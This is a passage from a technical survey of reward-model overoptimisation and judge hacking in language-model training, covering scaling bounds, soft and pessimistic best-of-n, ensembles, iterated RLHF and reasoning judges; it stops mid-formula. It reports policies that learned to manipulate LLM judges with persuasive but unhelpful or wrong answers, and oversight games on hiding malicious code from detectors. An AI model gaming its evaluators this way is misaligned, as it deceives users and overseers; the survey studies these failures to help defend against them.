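Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one four years later. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the attainable gain in true quality grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Their derivation uses a simplified world in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. Whatever method the policy uses to learn from the comparisons, its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

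$$\Delta \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof establishes the two limits separately, and the first comes from the KL divergence. The starting policy's choice doesn't depend on which answers are good, so the quality of the answer it chooses is at best a draw from a normal distribution centred on the average. By a standard inequality, a policy within $K$ nats of the starting policy can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. This limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

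The second limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the expected quality of an answer outside the set is only average. At best, the policy finds the top answer among $2pM$ normal draws, whose expected quality exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

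A policy can come close to this bound by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, using the comparisons on every pair of them, and picking the highest-ranked relevant answer that the KL budget allows. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, its gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ and $K$ are large.

The amount of optimisation, $K$, should therefore grow in line with $\log(pM)$. If $K$ is smaller, the policy leaves some of the information in the data unused, and if it is larger, the policy keeps choosing between answers without enough data to distinguish them. For best-of-n, $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so the number of draws should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

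The returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 40%. Doubling the limit would require $M^4$ comparisons instead of $M$.

The formula levels off at large $K$, whereas measured gold scores fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy to show that the limit is attainable. This proxy equals the exact expected quality of each answer given the comparisons, so optimising it can't lower expected quality. A real reward model can overrate answers unlike any in its data, so the formula describes the best attainable result but not the loss in quality from optimising further.

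To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while $\log M$ explained 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and $M$ 57.1%.

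The experiment gives stronger evidence against fast growth than for an exact formula. With clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the results better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies, by a small but statistically significant margin. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit dropped to about 95%, and $\log M$ did marginally better for the smallest proxy. They added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. They used no human labels, and instead of training a policy, they reweighted sampled answers to imitate training, which gave nearly the same fits.

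### Can the gold score turn more than once?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n and similar methods. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A falling gold score would therefore recover only in the last case, which they call "reward grokking".

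They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose the scorer ranks four groups of answers. From the lowest score to the highest, they are worthless answers (50% of draws), excellent ones (49%), worthless ones (0.99%) and excellent ones (0.01%). With excellent answers worth 1 and worthless ones 0, the expected quality of best-of-n is

$$0.99^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.9999^n$$

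This is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if average true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for many reward models, because they tend to score ordinary answers accurately and extreme ones inaccurately. But a developer can't assume it, and the sponge riddle shows that the gold score on a single prompt can drop and recover.

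### Trusting the top score less

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score. A very small $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, which always takes the highest-scoring answer, and a very large $\lambda$ ignores the scores. With many draws, the result approaches the policy that maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. In the example with a good, a fair and a poor answer, that policy reaches a quality of 0.86 at the best $\lambda$, while ordinary best-of-n reaches 0.84 at the best n.

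Khalaf and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by finding the point where proxy score and true reward stop being correlated among the selected answers. Until then, favouring higher scores more strongly improves quality. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. The best soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, from around 50 draws onwards. But the calibration needs true scores for a sample of answers, which might come from people or from a scorer that is impractical to run every time. If those true scores contain the same error as the proxy, the calibration will miss it.

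A robotics experiment in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had less encouraging results. A policy proposed 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored each for safety and progress. Soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when the predicted positions of objects were noisy.

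Each figure comes from the best of four settings, and the best setting differed between the types of error. Ordinary best-of-n reached 49.8% with an error-free simulator. Soft selection did better than that with a faulty simulator in two of the three cases, so part of its benefit probably didn't come from correcting the simulator's errors. The simulator predicted only five control steps ahead, so even without errors its score was a proxy for finishing the task safely.

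Soft selection also can't help when the scorer rates a dangerous action as perfectly safe. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the best progress score. Under position noise, this rule picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75.

#### Pessimism

Another approach is to treat a high score on a rare answer with suspicion. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the harsher chi-squared divergence. Maximising the score minus $\eta/2$ times this divergence gives each answer the probability

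$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\eta}\right)$$

where $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight now grows in a straight line with its score, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. In the three-answer example, the best choice of $\eta$ removes the fair answer entirely and holds the poor one to about 4%. Quality reaches 0.88, better than with a KL penalty.

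Huang, Block and colleagues approximate this policy without training, by drawing answers and accepting each with a probability that depends on its weight. They prove that, with $\eta$ fixed, drawing more answers never causes overoptimisation past a certain point, whereas best-of-n eventually gets worse. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and levelled off. The developer still has to choose $\eta$, and a very small value brings overoptimisation back.

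They also prove a limit on what any selection method can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers, and let $C$ measure how rare the ideal answers are under that policy. If a single ideal answer makes up 1% of draws, $C$ is 100. No method that works from samples and their scores can guarantee to come closer to the ideal policy than

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

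With $C = 100$ and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable shortfall in the worst case is 0.25. Reducing it requires a more accurate reward model or a starting policy that gives good answers more often.

### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too high should not also score too high with the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose the five models give an answer 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, so the single high score still has a large effect. The lowest score is 0.1. With half the variance as the penalty,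 the third method gives 0.25.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, the gain was up to about 75%. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation in either case, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

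Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Coste and colleagues still needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

Their labels came from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached less encouraging conclusions. They trained reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers but disagreed more and more as a policy was optimised against one of them. Models with different pretraining (initial training on general text) disagreed most. Two such models picked different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time.

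Ensembles of these more varied models worked best. In best-of-n summarisation, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

But all the members of an ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every ensemble member scored these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

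Errors that reward models share limit how much an ensemble can help. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and each reward model's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 0.5. Quality and all the error parts are independent and normally distributed. With one model, expected quality rises by 0.5 for each point of score. Averaging five models cuts the individual variance to 0.1 and raises the gain per point to 0.63. Even infinitely many models would only raise the gain to 0.67, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part.

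*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general proof that, as an ensemble grows, the optimised policy approaches the one obtained by optimising the members' common average. Reward hacking disappears if that average equals the true reward, but the policy learns any bias that all the members share. Adding models trained on the same data therefore has limited value, and agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is good.

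### Retraining on the policy's new answers

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the answers that the optimised policy now gives, and train the reward model again. The formula of Gao and colleagues predicts a large benefit. If $k$ rounds of training each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, the total gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

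The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best gold score. Gao and colleagues noted that this could hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at large distances. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

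The details of the procedure made a large difference. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Some of that advantage probably comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large. Combining the reward models from successive rounds helped little when they had 70 million parameters, but with 160 million it worked almost as well as pooling the data.

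Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, early overoptimisation carried over and later rounds could not undo it. By then the policy's answers had become less varied, so further training had a narrower range of answers to learn from. A better reward model therefore does not necessarily fix a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

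Every round needs new labels, and retraining a large reward model takes a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called R2M that reduces both demands. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates only a small part of the reward model at each training step. It forms new training pairs from the answers with the highest and lowest rewards in each group, so nobody has to label them.

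For a policy with 8 billion parameters, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the reward model's final layer on the reward model's own labels, without the activations, raised it to 31.0%. In summarisation, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, while the version without activations lowered it to 66.9%.

These results come from the end of training, and an LLM judge decided the wins on the chat benchmark, so they don't show how far the policy could be optimised before true quality began to fall. R2M also adds no new human judgements. If the reward model confidently prefers a bad answer, that preference becomes a training label, and the update is likely to reinforce the error.

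## Does a judge that reasons before scoring hold up better in training?

Most scorers in the experiments above were reward models. A reasoning judge may detect flaws that a single quick pass would miss, and it might be harder for a policy to exploit. In the most direct test, policies trained against reasoning judges reached much higher gold scores, but largely by learning to exploit the gold judge as well.

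### A controlled comparison

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the same design as Gao and colleagues, but their gold scorer was a large reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It read an instruction and an answer, reasoned at length, and gave a score from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its assessments to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 models can run with or without written reasoning, which makes the comparison fair.

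Liu and colleagues trained the non-reasoning judges to predict the gold judge's score directly. They first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, a technique called distillation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward these judges for scores close to the gold judge's, though this mainly stopped them from producing malformed verdicts. Reasoning judges need more compute to train and run, so the team built none larger than 8 billion parameters.

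Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for up to 1,200 steps. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Running a reasoning judge took as many servers as training the policy.

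Reasoning and non-reasoning judges looked about equally good on a fixed test. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 new examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

In training, however, every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, much as larger reward models had done for Gao and colleagues, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum score from their own judge, but their gold scores kept rising.

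### How the policies earned their high gold scores

The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues found the reason by reading the answers of the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to write answers that did not do what the user had asked but contained text that led the judge to score them highly. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already included rules against manipulative answers, and adding rules against this strategy did not help.

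The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored about 90% on creative writing, above far more capable models such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39% on the hard prompts, but a Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86% on them. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so not every policy finds a strategy that works this widely.

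The gold judge had the same weakness as the judges that imitated it, so the gold score never fell, which would have been the usual warning sign. The results show that reasoning judges lead a policy towards answers that the gold judge rates highly, but for the Llama policy, at least, those answers were much worse for the user.

### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high gold scores.

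| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of training policies against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Lower gold scores on average than with high effort |
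| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without distillation of the gold judge's reasoning, led to the same reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. Written criteria didn't replace reasoning either. When the gold judge wrote criteria for each instruction, an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9. The criteria also slightly improved the trained judge, but policies still learned to exploit the trained judge.

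More reasoning also generally led to higher gold scores. The low-effort judge wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer, the medium-effort one 200 and the high-effort one 982. When the reasoning judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores still fell as training went on, though they peaked higher and fell less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

Distillation may help explain the high gold scores, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning probably copies its mistakes too, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also learns to fool the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and still preferred many of these answers.

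Raychev and colleagues got their largest gains in creative writing from judges that didn't reason before scoring, so reasoning is not always the better choice. Its benefit seems to depend on how developers train the judge and what they count as a gain.

### What happens when the right answer is known

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so researchers don't need a gold judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. The reward came from a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasoned before giving its verdict. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

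This judge was overoptimised even though it reasoned before scoring. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write confident text that appealed to the judge instead of solving the problem. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A policy can therefore influence how much checking a reasoning judge does, a weakness that a scorer with fixed computation does not have.

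When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy learned to exploit it even faster. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment can't separate the effects of hidden reasoning and reply length.

The order in which a judge reasons may matter more than how long it reasons. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the results. The model had to answer without showing its working, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

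A judge told to work out the solution itself still accepted 72% of wrong answers when it could see the policy's answer. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. In the first case, the judge's supposedly independent solution seems to have followed the answer it was meant to check.

There is a simple reason why committing first works. If the judge solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

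$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer is wrong}) \;\leq\; 1 - P(\text{judge solves the problem})$$

where both probabilities refer to problems that the policy got wrong. The judge solved about 93% of these, so at most 7% of wrong answers could get through. Zhou also used this kind of judge as the reward in training, and wrong acceptances stayed at zero. But the method needs a problem with one short answer that the judge can find for itself. An essay has no such answer, and neither does a decision about whether a reply is dangerous, so extending the result to safety would take new experiments.

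### Judge quality or the capability gap?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this view, reward hacking depends on how strong the judge is relative to the policy. It may instead depend on the judge's own quality, regardless of the policy. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge fits either account, because weakening a judge lowers both its quality and its strength relative to the policy.

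Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) tried to separate them with 12 pairs of judge and policy. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judges came from several model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without written reasoning. The table shows seven of the pairs. AUC here measures how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones before training.

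| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Wrong acceptances, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.16 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.27 → 0.89 |
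| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.56 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.22 → 0.54 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09, while the judge went from accepting 68% of its answers to accepting all of them. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed the same, but the judge accepted nearly three times as many wrong answers. The wrong answers it accepted were fluent, ordinary-looking solutions. One worked through a problem about drawings correctly up to the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

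Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairs. To test whether the judges' rewards were the cause, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answer. The larger policy then gained 0.054, so its failure to improve under the judges came from their rewards. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve might have had other causes. However, its collapse under the weak judge can be attributed to that judge's rewards, since its accuracy ended at 0.32 when it was trained with correct rewards.

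Wang measured the depth of hacking as the rise in the wrong-acceptance rate divided by the largest rise possible. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, giving a depth of $(0.47 - 0.16)/(1 - 0.16) = 0.37$. Judges that were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers at the start were hacked less deeply. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges were also hacked less deeply within each model family, but size predicted depth poorly across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters that faced the smaller policy, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

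To test the gap account, Wang defined the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{policy accuracy}}{1-\text{policy accuracy}}$$

For a single policy the second term is constant, so the gap and AUC rank the judges in the same order, and only comparisons between policies can separate the two accounts. The 3-billion judge's gap over the smaller policy (2.40) was larger than the 7-billion judge's gap over the larger policy (1.49), so the gap account predicts that the 3-billion judge should resist hacking for at least as long. Instead, hacking reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3-billion judge and 90 with the 7-billion judge. A second pair of comparisons gave the same result.

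This is limited evidence that judge quality matters more than the gap. With 12 pairs, Wang could not show statistically that AUC predicts the outcome better than the gap does. The policies were tiny by current standards, each pair had only two to four runs, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception, a 0.6-billion-parameter judge paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, showed no sign of a gap effect, but it solved problems about as well as the policy and came from a different family. Kenton and colleagues are most concerned about a policy far more capable than its judge, and that case remains almost untested.

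Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, are often on the gap side of this argument because they model oversight as a contest between players of unequal ability. They use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system it oversees has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

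which is 50% for equal ratings and 9% if the overseer is 400 points behind. These ratings measure skill at a particular game, and Engels and colleagues found that general ability affects that skill differently in different games. When models had to hide or detect malicious code, the hiders' rating rose faster with general ability than the detectors' did. In debates with a judge, by contrast, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. The judge's own ability therefore decided the result, as the judge-quality account would predict. None of these games involved training a policy against the overseer, so they say little about how quickly reward hacking develops.

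A more capable policy can also reduce the judge's errors, because a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. When Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model could show its working, it got 84% of answers right, and training raised the judge's acceptance rate to only 0.09 above true accuracy. When the model answered without showing its working, the difference was 0.74.

### Why a fixed accuracy test can mislead

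AUC was a useful guide in Wang's experiments, where the judges were general models used without further training, but it can fail badly for models trained for judging. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two mathematics judges, one a fine-tuned version of the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one.

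Lyu and colleagues argue that a policy learns to exploit a judge's flaw only if it produces the exploit often enough during training. They multiplied how often the policy produced a known exploit by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers at each training step. An exploit that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about five times per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded less than once per step on average, so training reinforces it much more slowly.

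The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest product. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Over the 24 runs with the main set of judges, the product separated exploited from unexploited flaws with an AUC of 0.974. The judge's ordinary accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing, but this comparison included only four judges, so it is weak evidence that accuracy is harmful.

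This result changes the argument over the capability gap, because it means the risk depends on the particular policy as well as the judge. A more capable policy might be more dangerous because it produces effective exploits more often, even if its general ability has no direct effect. But Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced the exploits naturally, so they had to add examples to its earlier training. The method also covers only known exploits.

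The difficulty of the problems mattered as well, because of how GRPO calculates its rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $q$ of eight answers is accepted, each accepted answer gets a normalised reward of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted answer in its group, but only 0.54 if five other answers are also accepted. Few honest answers succeed on hard problems, so a successful exploit there gets a large advantage and training strengthens it quickly. All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems.

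### Do hacks carry over to other judges?

If each judge had its own weaknesses, a second judge could catch answers that had fooled the first. Wang had a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges, and the results, on the same measure of depth, were mixed. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly affected the Llama judge, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges partly fooled the Llama judge too, with depths of 0.07 to 0.36.

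Zhou reports stronger transfer. After training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge. On Wang's scale, these rises would be about 0.17 and 0.65, so Zhou's Llama result is closer to Wang's than it first appears. The comparison is rough because Zhou scored all of the policy's wrong answers, while Wang scored only those the first judge had accepted.

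Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree didn't help much. They still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, whereas judges with independent errors would have accepted about 47%. As with ensembles of reward models, the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. The most worrying result is still from Liu and colleagues, who found that training against a judge with 4 billion parameters produced answers that fooled much larger models.

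### Safety judges as rewards

Judging mathematics is very different from judging whether a reply is dangerous. In a more relevant test, *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters against safety judges. Their main judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns a probability that a reply is harmful, with no written reasoning. They tracked replies that Jev confidently rated safe but another safety model classified as harmful.

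The results were milder than in mathematics. With Jev's probability as the reward, confidently accepted harm fell in all 11 runs, including from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful requests in the main run. Training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed, so the missed harm usually made up a growing share of what remained. The policies also became harder to attack on a standard benchmark.

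When Lee and colleagues rounded the same judge's probability to a yes or no, confidently accepted harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all eight replies receive the same reward. For harmful prompts, this happened 92% of the time with the yes-or-no reward and 70 to 75% of the time with probabilities. Scores on the same benchmark still improved under the yes-or-no reward, so the benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

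More capable judges might not have caught what Jev missed. Human reviewers found 10 harmful replies among those that Jev had confidently accepted, and the strongest LLM judges tested flagged only one. These cases were borderline, however, as the two reviewers often disagreed and had not both independently called any of the 10 harmful. The experiment is direct evidence about safety training, but the policies were learning from the judge, which differs from trying to get past it at runtime.

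### Updating the judge along with the policy

Developers can update judges during training, just as they can update reward models. One reason to do so, according to *EvoRS* (2026), is that a scorer accurate on a fixed set of answers may fail to distinguish between the policy's newer ones.

One method, from *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), divides the judge into two models. The first reads a group of the policy's current answers and writes yes-or-no criteria for comparing them, each with a weight. The second, which never changes, applies the criteria to each answer. Training alternates between the model that writes the criteria and the policy. If $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $\bar{v}_m$ is the share of answers that meet it, part of the first model's reward is

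$$\frac{\sum_m w_m\, \bar{v}_m (1 - \bar{v}_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A criterion that half the answers meet contributes 0.25 times its weight to the reward, while one that every answer meets contributes nothing. This favours criteria that tell the current answers apart, but it doesn't ensure that they score the better answers higher, because swapping every yes and no would leave the reward unchanged. The method therefore also rewards criteria that put a separate set of already ranked answers in the right order.

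When all the models had 8 billion parameters, the policy's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 38.5% to 67.1%. It rose to only 58.5% with fixed criteria written by a 235-billion-parameter model. In a second round, an updated criteria-writer improved the policy more than the old one did. LLM judges scored the chat benchmarks, which is a serious weakness given the findings of Liu and colleagues, but the policies also improved on mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers. None of these tests directly measured resistance to hacking. A policy could still learn to exploit the model that applies the criteria, since that model stays fixed.

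*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model and adds penalties for reward hacking. A separate language model searches the policy's recent answers for new signs of hacking and describes each one as a behaviour to penalise. An LLM judge then checks later answers for those behaviours. This method can respond to hacks that nobody predicted, but only after they appear, and only if the language model detects them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and evaluators that develop together often end up with the same blind spots.

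Kenton and colleagues left the judge unchanged and trained a critic to help it. The same model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role, argued that the solution was wrong. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak instead of declining. For the weakened judge, letting the policy reply to the criticism raised accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge reached with a critic alone.

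The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably end with the critic exploiting the judge.

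## How does the goal of a safety filter differ from the goal of the policy?

Developers can use the same scorer to train a policy and to filter its answers, but the two jobs have different goals, and the training of a reward model has a third:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Policy:}\quad & \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) \\
\text{Reward model:}\quad & \min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \\
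\text{Filter:}\quad & \min_{t}\ C_{\text{miss}}\, b\, M(t) + C_{\text{false}}\,(1-b)\, F(t)
\end{aligned}$$

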